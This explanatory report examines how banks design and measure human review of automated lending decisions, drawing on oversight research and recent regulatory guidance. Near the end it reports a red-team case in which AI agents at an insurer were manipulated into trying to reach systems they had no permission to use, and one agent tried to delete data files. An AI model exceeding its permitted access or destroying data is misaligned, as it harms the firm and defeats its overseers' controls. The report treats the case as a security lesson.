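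A veto window looks like required approval on paper but protects far fewer people. If a bank will pay out 500 loans at noon unless an officer stops them, and its one officer has time to open only 40 in the four hours before, the other 460 go out unseen. The bank's records will still show that an officer could have stopped any of them. A random audit protects even fewer individual customers, but it gives the bank an estimate of the software's error rate.

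A second independent decision exposes almost every error, but only a few large loans would justify the cost. Using another AI model would be cheaper, but AI checkers have their own weaknesses. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models checking AI-written clinical notes had particular trouble noticing omissions, and five kinds of remedy failed to fix this. An AI checker could likewise miss a debt that a lender's software left out of a summary.

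An appeals process misses people who never appeal, as Green (2021) notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. A bank can combine designs to cover this gap, for example by referring uncertain refusals to a human reviewer, auditing a sample of the rest and letting every refused applicant appeal.

### Staffing the review

Reviewing 500 referrals a day at six minutes each takes 50 hours. A reviewer who can concentrate on cases for six hours a day can review 60, so the bank needs nine reviewers on duty, and more on the payroll to cover leave and illness.

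If the bank has only five reviewers on duty, they can clear 300 cases a day. After five days, 1,000 applicants are waiting, which is more than three days' work even if no new cases arrive. The reviewers could instead cut their time to 3.6 minutes a case, and no queue would form. But the bank measured its catch rate at six minutes a case, so it would not know the rate at 3.6. Managers see a queue at once but notice a lower catch rate only if they test for it, so they will tend to prefer the hurried reviews.

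The number of referrals can also change without anyone intending it. If a new version of the model refers 8% of 10,000 cases instead of 5%, the review work rises from 50 hours a day to 80. The bank should therefore limit how many cases the software processes so that reviewers can handle the referrals, and treat a growing queue as a reason to slow down.

IMDA recommends keeping approval requests short and clear about the risk, since reviewers struggle with long logs and raw data. Tencent's coding agent, for example, explains a complicated command in plain language before asking a developer to approve it. This saves time, but the explanation comes from the system under review and may repeat that system's mistake, so someone reviewing a loan should be able to open the original payslip with one click from the income figure.

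### When reviewers add more errors than they remove

In the table, requiring reviewers to approve every case makes the results worse. Of the 10,000 decisions, 100 are wrong and 9,900 are right. Reviewers correct half of the wrong decisions, leaving 50 errors, but they also overturn 2% of the right ones, which adds 198. The total number of errors rises from 100 to 248. This is a base-rate problem. When errors are rare, even a low rate of false overrides applies to so many correct decisions that it can add more errors than review removes.

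Let p be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the rate at which reviewers overturn correct decisions. Review reduces the number of errors only if

pc > (1 − p)f

which gives

p > f / (c + f).

With c = 50% and f = 2%, review helps only if the software is wrong in more than 3.8% of cases. The referred cases easily meet this condition, because the software is wrong in 12% of them. The earlier condition, that review be worth its cost, is separate, and a class of decisions could meet either one without the other.

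These counts treat all errors as equally serious. If a missed error did five times as much harm as a false override, the 50 corrections would outweigh the 198 new mistakes. If the two are equally harmful, the bank needs to reduce false overrides to about 0.5% before reviewing every case is worthwhile. It could require a second reviewer to confirm each override, which would add 248 cases to review rather than another 10,000. But a reviewer who has to justify overrides but not acceptances may stop overriding, so the bank would also have to check that the catch rate didn't fall.

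### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias lowers the catch rate. Green distinguishes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. A loan officer makes an error of omission if they miss a forged payslip because the software didn't flag it, and an error of commission if they refuse a loan on the software's advice even though the applicant's bank statements show a steady income.

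Reviewers can trust an algorithm too little as well as too much. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment, and it leads to false overrides, in which reviewers reverse correct decisions. The same group of reviewers can show both tendencies, so training them to be more sceptical may only replace missed errors with false overrides.

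The strength of automation bias depends on the people and the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the general public changed a correct answer to follow wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US military academy. People can miss errors much more often. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted.

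A study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already done a timed arithmetic task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had performed well.

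About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans mildly. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI, which did not use those two attributes. The researchers told participants which system they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference. Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, while those with the fair AI showed no such preference and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

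Participants also ignored much of the advice, although it did shift whom they discriminated against. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

### Reviewers who intervene least where the advice is worst

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 short profiles, along with a prediction from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers chose the two kinds of prediction to be almost identical. One group had to submit the prediction as it was, while the other could adjust it first.

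Participants who could adjust the predictions did so 63% of the time, so they were not simply confirming them. But their final answers were off by an average of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 for the group that could not adjust them. The participants who could make adjustments also felt more confident in their answers.

The pattern of their corrections was worse than the small loss of accuracy suggests. Sele and Chugunova classed the worst quarter of predictions, which were at least 26 points off, as large errors. Participants adjusted 60% of those and 64% of the others. When they intervened, they moved the large errors by an average of 9.6 points and the smaller ones by 11.3. A bank that relies on reviewers to catch serious errors needs them to intervene more often, and make bigger changes, when the error is large.

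One explanation is that a large error may not be obvious. The participants had the same nine facts about each student as the model, received no feedback, and could not find out what made an unusual student unusual. A loan officer who sees only the data the software used is in much the same position, but the results may not carry over to an officer who can telephone the applicant.

### Reviewers who resisted a wrong score

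Two studies of experienced staff at work had more favourable results. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child welfare hotline whose staff decide which reports to investigate. For a time, the software showed some miscalculated risk scores, but staff decisions matched the correct scores, which staff had not seen, better than the displayed ones. Staff still chose to investigate about 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did this even though overriding the software required a supervisor's approval.

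Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a selective American university during its 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models that predicted applicants' chances of admission with similar accuracy but gave 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each applicant, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. If officers followed the scores closely, applicants whose higher score was shown should have been admitted more often.

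They did so by only 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Larger gaps between the two scores didn't produce a consistently larger effect. The data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed got in, so an effect of one point would still have raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

The experiment also can't show whether the officers were good at oversight. They may have weighed the score carefully against the essays and references, or they may have ignored it. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files to read first, and never used it as a cut-off. A score presented as a recommendation, with a button to accept it, might have far more influence. Lee and colleagues warn against reading their result as a general endorsement of human review.

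### Do people and AI decide better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but they did worse than the better of the people or the AI alone by 0.23.

When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to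 trust the AI.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies, and covered 420 papers by October 2026. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself.

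In the newer data, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This comparison was exploratory, so something else about those experiments may explain the result, but *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect it. If a person and an AI draw on the same information, the person may treat the AI's agreement as new evidence and count the same facts twice. In that model, when the overlap is severe, the AI should decide alone as soon as it becomes more accurate than the person. When the overlap is moderate, the person remains useful for longer, because each has some information the other lacks.

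For the bank, this is a reason to give reviewers a job the software can't do. It could ask an officer to find out why an applicant's income fell in March, rather than to estimate the default risk again from the same file. The experiments measured only performance on the task, so the legal and personal reasons for involving a person still apply.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Reviewers get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer, an effect well known from airport security. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. At 2%, they also decided faster that nothing was there and looked at fewer objects in each image.

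Experience doesn't necessarily help. *When experience does not promote expertise* found that security professionals also failed to detect fake identity documents when fakes were rare, and that telling people after each document whether they had been right did not solve the problem.

If a bank's software improves and errors fall from 5% of cases to 0.5%, its reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. For the same reason, a trial in which half the cases contain an error will make reviewers look better at catching errors than they will be at work.

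Asking several people to judge each case helps only if each of them is reasonably good. When three reviewers work independently and the majority decides, the majority misses about 35% of errors if each reviewer misses 40%, but about 65% if each misses 60%, which is worse than a single reviewer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling judgments generally reduced errors, but did not reduce misses in a condition where only 10% of images contained the target and individuals already missed more than half of the targets.

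### Green's case against oversight policies

Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials be free to depart from the software's advice, and some call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that people mostly can't. Police officers in London, for instance, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

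Green also objects that such policies make flawed systems look acceptable. If officials don't trust an algorithm without a person to correct it, they should improve it or stop using it, but a promise of human oversight lets them deploy it anyway. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered criticism by calling it only a second opinion that staff would review.

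Human review can also shift blame from those who chose the system to those who operate it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology suppliers blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the investigators had not chosen to buy it. In the bank's case, a clerk with 72 seconds per application could be blamed for the results of a workload that a manager set.

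One reply is that better design can make oversight work. Green accepts that some improvement is likely, for example if reviewers record a preliminary decision before they see the software's. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a narrower kind of help. Reviewers checked whether court filings against people who had not responded to a debt claim met the legal requirements. A tool that cited the relevant passages raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by 24% to 34%. It helped them check specific facts, such as the date of the last payment, which is easier than judging whether a prediction is sound.

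Green doubts that design can solve the whole problem, because organisations adopt algorithms where they outperform people and then ask those people to find the algorithms' mistakes. Judging an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one. Even perfect review would not justify a system whose purpose is wrong.

Another reply concerns the reviewer's position. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight can reduce risk if the reviewer meets four conditions:

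- causal power, meaning that the reviewer's intervention changes what happens
- epistemic access, meaning that the reviewer knows enough about the case, the system and the available remedies
- self-control, meaning that the reviewer can stay attentive and act on a decision
- fitting intentions, meaning that the reviewer wants to prevent the harm

A clerk who has a working override button but sees only a score, has too little time and earns a bonus for speed fails three of these. Fox Rothschild (2025), a US law firm, summarises a report in which the EU's data protection supervisor likewise says reviewers should be able to override decisions without fear of repercussions. In interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants whose view of fairness conflicted with their company's interests put the company first, and asked for better guidance on when to override. A bank that wants its reviewers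 to reject bad decisions should not count the resulting delays against them.

Green proposes moving responsibility from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not proceed without approval. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly calls for an integrated system that monitors outcomes and gives reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases.

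These replies are compatible. A private lender is unlikely to hold a public vote on its software, but its board could refuse to approve a system until someone has measured how often reviewers catch the system's errors under normal working conditions. That would answer part of Green's criticism, since the board could no longer treat having reviewers as evidence that review works.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

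The easiest measure of a reviewer is how often they override the software. IMDA warns that a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. However, the rate combines the software's quality with the reviewer's:

override rate = pc + (1 − p)f

Three very different operations could each have an override rate of 0.5%.

| Software's decisions that are wrong | Errors that reviewers catch | Correct decisions that reviewers overturn | Wrong decisions after review |
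|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | None | None |
| 5% | 10% | None | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | None | 0.5% | 0.6% |

In the first case, the software and the reviewers are both excellent. In the second, the reviewers let nearly all the errors through. In the third, the software is good, but the reviewers make the results worse.

The rate at which staff agree with software can't by itself show whether they rely on it too much. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* notes that staff in a Catalan prison system agree with its software for predicting reoffending 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the software's positive predictions are correct. This may be automation bias, or staff may reasonably be accepting the warnings as a precaution, since even a useful warning will often prove wrong when few prisoners reoffend.

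A high override rate doesn't prove that review is good either. Green cites studies in which people's overrides usually made decisions worse, and criticises official guidance that treats frequent disagreement as evidence of meaningful oversight. If a bank set a target of overriding 5% of decisions, reviewers could meet it by changing correct ones. The override rate is more useful as a warning sign. If it falls from 3% to 0.5% in a month while the software and the applicants stay the same, someone should find out why.

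### Measuring the reviewers

IMDA also recommends tracking response times, since very quick approvals can indicate fatigue or automation bias. A reviewer who approves a 20-page application in nine seconds cannot have read it. A slow response proves less, because the reviewer may have left the file open during lunch. Comparing times across cases is more informative. A reviewer who spends as long on a simple renewal as on an application with contradictory payslips is probably not adjusting to the difficulty.

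IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. The comparison is fair only if the bank assigns cases at random, and even then the outlier may be the only one doing the job properly.

The bank can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. Airports do this by projecting images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a screener who spots the image learns at once that it was fake, and a screener whose monthly results fall below the standard must take remedial training. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* adds that planted images make targets less rare and give screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get.

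A bank that adds ten altered applications a day to its 500 referrals will have 100 results after two working weeks. If reviewers catch 50, the true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. If they catch ten out of only 20, it could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The bank must also make sure that no decision on an altered application can take effect, even if the reviewer approves it.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including the subtle ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts detected 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They also didn't always act on their doubts. They agreed much less with the wrong ratings than with the correct ones, but revised their own ratings at similar rates, in 21% of the wrong cases and 17% of the correct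 ones. A bank should therefore record both whether the reviewer noticed a problem and whether they changed the decision.

Planted errors don't show how often reviewers overturn correct decisions. For that, the bank can use blind re-decision, in which another officer decides the case again without seeing the software's answer or the first reviewer's. In the earlier example, re-deciding all 248 overrides at 15 minutes each would take 62 hours and show that only about one override in five was right. Blind re-decision is much less efficient at finding missed errors. Among the 9,752 decisions that reviewers accepted, 50 are wrong, so a random sample of 500 would contain only two or three errors.

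Targeted sampling selects the cases most likely to contain missed errors. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tests whether software treated an applicant differently because of characteristics such as sex or race. The method changes those details to match the favoured group, scores the applicant again and ranks cases by how far the score moves. In a test that used US census records in place of job applications, reviewing the top 5% of cases found 55% of the people the software rejected but would have accepted if those details had been changed. Choosing cases by group membership found 6%.

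Part of that advantage comes from the definition of harm, because Barach counted people as harmed if the same change of details reversed the decision. The method can't find discrimination through details it doesn't change, such as a postcode that reflects ethnicity. A bank should use targeted samples to find errors and random samples to estimate how many there are. If it mixed the two, an error rate of 12% in the targeted cases could look like the rate for all customers.

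### When no reviewer is available

Every design that depends on a person needs a rule for nights, holidays and sudden absences. Where a person must approve the decision, the case can wait, in line with IMDA's default of denying the agent's action. A veto window needs an extra safeguard so that an officer's absence doesn't count as consent. The bank can have the payment system hold everything unless an officer has logged in and opened the queue.

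Denying a request because no reviewer is available can do harm. If an agent proposes renewing a customer's overdraft, for example, refusing could bounce the customer's rent payment, so the bank should keep the existing arrangement in place until someone can review the case. For each class of decision, managers need to work out in advance which outcome does the least harm while a case waits, then test that default by taking the reviewers offline for an hour. If the software lets applications through during that hour, it has more authority than the bank's policy gives it.

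## Credit decisions in banks

Banks use most of these controls together when they lend. Software has scored loan applications for decades, so lenders have established ways to divide the work between software and staff. The customer in the earlier example asks for $15,000 and has an estimated 3% chance of default.

### From application to decision

The software first checks the application against the bank's policy rules, which apply regardless of the applicant's score. The bank might require a verified identity, no bankruptcy in the past six years, and debt payments below 40% of income. Some rules, such as the minimum age, are absolute, but others allow exceptions, so an officer might review an application with debt payments at 42% of income.

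Applicants who pass then receive a score, and a higher score means a lower risk. Developers often build the scale so that a fixed number of points, 40 at this bank, doubles the odds of repayment. At a score of 660, ten borrowers repay for each one who defaults. The ratio rises to 20 to one at 700 and 40 to one at 740. A 3% chance of default corresponds to a score of about 728.

The bank also needs a cut-off, the score below which it expects to lose money. Let p be the chance of default, G the profit on a loan that the customer repays and L the loss on one that defaults. Lending pays if

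(1 − p)G > pL

which means that the odds of repayment, (1 − p)/p, must exceed L/G. If a $15,000 loan earns the bank $1,200 when repaid and costs it $12,000 when it fails, the odds must be better than ten to one, so the cut-off is 660.

The bank sends applications with scores near 660, the cut-off for approval, to officers. A small piece of extra information could change the right decision for an applicant at 665. An officer would have to discover something that tripled the estimated risk before it made sense to refuse an applicant at 728.

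| Score | Estimated chance of default | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 700 or more | Under 5% | The software approves the loan, if it is within the cap |
| 660–699 | 5–9% | Referral, with a recommendation to approve |
| 620–659 | 9–17% | Referral, with a recommendation to refuse |
| Below 620 | Over 17% | The software prepares a refusal, which an officer must confirm |

The customer with 728 points is in the top band, but the bank caps automatic loans at $5,000, so this application also becomes a referral. It goes to an underwriter, an officer who assesses lending risk. This underwriter can approve loans of up to $50,000. Many lenders set a lower limit for applicants who score below the cut-off. The same underwriter might be able to lend such an applicant only $10,000, and might need a second signature to do so.

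### Overrides above and below the cut-off

An underwriter makes a low-side override by approving an applicant below the cut-off, and a high-side override by refusing one above it. Lenders track the two separately because they have different causes and leave different evidence.

Low-side overrides, in which underwriters approve applicants who scored below the cutoff, produce loans, so the bank eventually learns whether the underwriters were right. Suppose underwriters approve loans of $15,000 each for 500 applicants with scores of 620 to 659, a range in which the software predicts that 12% will default.

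| Defaults among the 500 | Bank's profit or loss | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $270,000 profit | Underwriters know something useful that the score leaves out |
| 60 | $192,000 loss | Underwriters choose no better than chance |
| 100 | $720,000 loss | Underwriters choose badly, perhaps because of sales targets or persuasive applicants |

With 500 loans, luck alone could produce anywhere from about 46 to 74 defaults, so the bank could conclude little from a result of 55. Even 25 defaults wouldn't show that the cut-off is too high, because the underwriters picked those 500 people for a reason, and the applicants they turned down might have defaulted much more often.

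High-side overrides produce no loans, so the bank can't observe whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem. Suppose underwriters refuse 400 applicants whom the software gives an average 7% chance of default. If that estimate is right, the bank has turned away 372 good borrowers to avoid 28 bad ones, and given up about $110,000. If the underwriters noticed real warning signs and 20% would have defaulted, the refusals saved $576,000. The bank can't tell from its repayment records which is true.

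The bank therefore has to rely on the underwriters' recorded reasons. If 300 of the 400 refusals mention payslips with the same suspicious layout, the software is probably missing a fraud, and the bank should add a check for it. If the recorded reason is usually just "other", nobody can tell whether the underwriters had good grounds, and the bank should have a second underwriter decide a sample of the cases again.

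Combining the two kinds of override can also hide discrimination. Suppose a bank has 1,000 men and 1,000 women on each side of the cut-off.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off, refused by an underwriter | 40 | 80 |
| Below the cut-off, approved by an underwriter | 100 | 60 |
| Overrides as a share of all 2,000 applicants | 7% | 7% |

The overall rate is identical, yet underwriters refuse twice as many women with passing scores and make fewer exceptions for women with failing ones. The bank should investigate such a pattern, although it would not prove discrimination, because the applicants may differ in other ways. One reason to investigate is that bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre experiment applied their own preferences to decisions that an AI had already graded.

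### The reasons owed on refusal

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses a consumer must give the specific main reasons or explain how to obtain them. The lender cannot merely say that the applicant failed its internal standards or did not reach the required score. According to the regulation's official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

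The reasons a lender gives for a refusal must come from the stage at which the application failed. If a lender automatically refuses an applicant because of a bankruptcy, it must say so. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must be factors in the score. If the score fell in a middle band and an underwriter then refused the application, the commentary requires reasons from both the score and the underwriter's assessment. A lender can't meet that requirement unless underwriters record their real reasons at the time.

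With a simple points-based score, a lender can find the reasons for a refusal by subtraction. Suppose an applicant scores 640, and the average score of applicants who just pass is 662. The applicant has 18 fewer points than those applicants average for existing debts, 6 fewer for time in the current job and 4 fewer for recent credit applications, but 6 more for payment history. The lender would list the first three factors, starting with the debts. More complex models are harder to explain because the effect of one factor can depend on another. Different methods of dividing the score among the factors may then give different reasons for the same refusal, so the lender should choose its method in advance and check that it reflects how the model behaves.

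The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to an explanation and a human review when a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. The lender must tell refused applicants about this right. The right applies even when the decision is only partly automated, so, as under the SCHUFA ruling, a lender can't avoid providing the explanation and review just by having an officer sign the refusal.

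### How much lending software decides alone

Upstart, a US company whose software assesses borrowers for banks and credit unions, reported in its filings that about nine in ten loans made through its platform in 2024 were fully automated. A figure like this covers only the loans that were made, so it doesn't measure how often software refuses applicants. Suppose a lender's software approves 270 of 1,000 applications on its own, and officers approve 30 and refuse the other 700. Software would have approved 90% of the loans but decided only 27% of the applications.

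In the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 survey of UK financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey counted uses, not individual decisions, so a system that approves a million loans counted the same as one that sorts a few hundred emails. It also left out automated decisions based on simple scorecards that firms did not consider AI.

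Banks appear to be more cautious about using AI in lending than in back-office work. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reports rapid adoption in operations and risk management but slower adoption for core financial decisions that affect customers directly, partly because of concerns about explaining them. None of these sources gives the share of all bank lending that software decides alone.

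### SR 26-2 and the models it leaves out

On 17 April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on models, SR 11-7 from 2011, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 covers complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. This definition includes credit scores but excludes fixed policy rules such as a minimum age.

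Banks should match their scrutiny of a model to its materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business, measured for example by the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. Regulators generally consider models riskier if they manage financial risk or help meet regulatory requirements. A score used on $2 billion of loans would need thorough testing. For a model that predicts branch visits, the bank might only need to record that it exists, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it more material.

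This grading mostly reflects risks to the bank. The regulators define model risk by its adverse financial consequences, giving examples such as losses, accounting errors and poor management decisions. A model that wrongly refuses 200 seasonal workers a day may cost a large bank little, so a bank that applied only SR 26-2 could underrate the harm to them. Fair-lending law and the duty to give reasons still apply.

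The regulators rely on "effective challenge", an idea carried over from SR 11-7. Experts examine a model critically throughout its life, and they need enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed. If a bank's analysts find that the 700-point threshold lets through too many bad loans, they must be able to get it raised even if the sales department objects. Because they examine the model as a whole, they can find patterns that an underwriter who sees one file at a time would miss.

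Banks should normally validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, they should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely, and they should make its weaknesses known. They should also do more analysis before using a model for a new purpose, such as applying a score tested on credit cards to business loans. SR 11-7 had called for reviewing each model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 lets the timing vary with the model and its use.

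None of this is binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from SR 26-2, though they may still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and AI agents because both are new and changing quickly. Other kinds of AI remain in scope. The regulators expect banks to use their existing risk management to decide what controls the excluded systems need. In its April bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

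A lender can easily have both kinds of system in one process. Suppose an agent reads payslips and passes each applicant's income to a conventional credit-scoring model. SR 26-2 covers the scoring model but not the agent. If the agent reads $3,000 a month as $8,000, even a well-validated model will rank the applicant too high. The bank should test the two together on real payslips and check the final decisions. It also has to set the agent's cap and decide when the agent needs approval, since SR 26-2 does neither.

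US regulators may prefer to leave much of this to banks. Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter regulation of low-risk AI. It therefore matters who decides which uses are low-risk. A bank might classify an agent that extracts incomes from payslips as a clerical tool, even though its errors could change thousands of loan decisions.

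### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The FSB published its draft in June 2026 and its final report on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the final practices, which are all voluntary. The right-hand column gives an example of how a lender might apply each.

| Practice | Example for a lender |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | The board decides whether software may refuse customers as well as approve them |
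| 2. Governance and accountability | A named manager answers for automatic approvals |
| 3. AI risk management | Staff keep a register of every model and agent that affects a loan |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | Managers revise limits and retrain staff as the technology changes |
| 5. Risk assessment | Analysts reassess the score before the bank raises its cap |
| 6. Technology selection | The bank keeps a simple score if a complex one predicts no better |
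| 7. Data governance | Staff check recorded incomes against original documents |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | The bank can find the reasons for each refusal, or adds other controls |
| 9. Performance management | Analysts compare expected defaults with actual ones |
| 10. Human oversight | Underwriters decide the riskier loans and have time to read them |
| 11. Cyber and ICT security | Testers try to trick an agent into approving a forged application |
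| 12. Third-party risk management | The bank can keep lending if a supplier withdraws its model |

Smaller firms and those with less risky uses can apply fewer of the practices or adapt them. This makes the list workable for a small credit union, but two banks could both claim to follow it while giving their software very different levels of authority.

The FSB describes a large bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business and found that it did not consistently beat the simpler model already in use. The new model's training data also didn't represent the conditions it would face. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. In another case, DIGIT reports, testers at a large life insurer manipulated AI agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. A lender should expect similar attempts from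 fraudsters, which is another reason to enforce an agent's limits in the payment system.

For agents that move money, the FSB's draft suggests requiring one or two people to approve transactions above a set value, preventing agents from making payments directly, and recording the agents' actions. It also suggests deciding in advance which changes in performance would change how a system is overseen. The final report goes further on approval. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) says it calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, and more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses. For example, a lender could require a person to approve any loan above $5,000, any payment to a newly added account, and any application whose stated income differs from tax records by more than 20%.

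The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". Its final report instead warns that agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. A bank would be ignoring this warning if it gave an agent an underwriter's $50,000 limit because the agent had completed the same training exercises.

### Doubts about a human in the loop

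Regulators want human oversight, but some doubt that it should always mean a person approving each decision. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered overall accountability more important. The Asian Banker attributes the FSB's approach partly to the limits of human review at scale. According to the FSB's draft, banks with many AI systems may need other AI systems to monitor them and alert staff. The draft also says banks should give reviewers the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and should investigate those who approve everything.

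The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the territory's banking regulator, has stressed human control and accountability. In a 2024 circular on generative AI, it told banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stages of using customer-facing systems. At a conference in 2026, its head of enforcement, Raymond Chan, said that AI was now sometimes making decisions as well as assisting. According to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026), Chan said the HKMA would never accept a bank blaming a machine for a failure of its internal controls.

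The financial industry broadly agrees that a reviewer's presence is not enough. In its response to the FSB's draft, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) argued that regulators should judge oversight by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step exists. It asked the FSB not to imply that every use of AI needs human oversight. For low-risk and internal uses, it preferred automated alerts, independent tests and comparisons with other models over manual checks that add little. It also objected to the phrase "synthetic employees". UK Finance, the British banking trade body, supported the draft but wanted the final version to stay as flexible.

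GFMA's standard could be stricter than simply requiring human approval, because a bank would have to show that its oversight catches errors. It could test this by planting errors for reviewers to find. But unless the standard requires a catch rate or a similar measure, a bank could use "effective in practice" to justify removing reviewers without proving that their replacement works better. The argument for fewer manual checks is also much stronger for software that summarises internal documents than for software that refuses loans.

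Accountability can't replace review entirely, because holding a manager responsible a year later doesn't help an applicant whom the software wrongly refuses today. A bank also needs a way to correct individual refusals quickly.

### An agent that drafts and a lender that approves

Bank of Singapore, the private banking arm of the Singaporean bank OCBC, has to establish how wealthy clients made their money, as a safeguard against money laundering. An AI agent reads clients' documents and drafts a source-of-wealth report. Staff check the report, and people decide whether the bank accepts the client. The bank said in 2025 that the agent had cut the time needed to write a report from as much as ten days to about an hour.

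An automatic lender gives its software far more authority than a bank gives software that vets new clients, and lending may be the simpler task. The difference in authority makes sense because lending errors usually do less harm and are found sooner. A bad $5,000 loan costs the lender at most a few thousand dollars, and missed payments will usually reveal it within months. Accepting a client whose fortune came from corruption can lead to a criminal investigation, and the bank may not discover the mistake for years, if ever.

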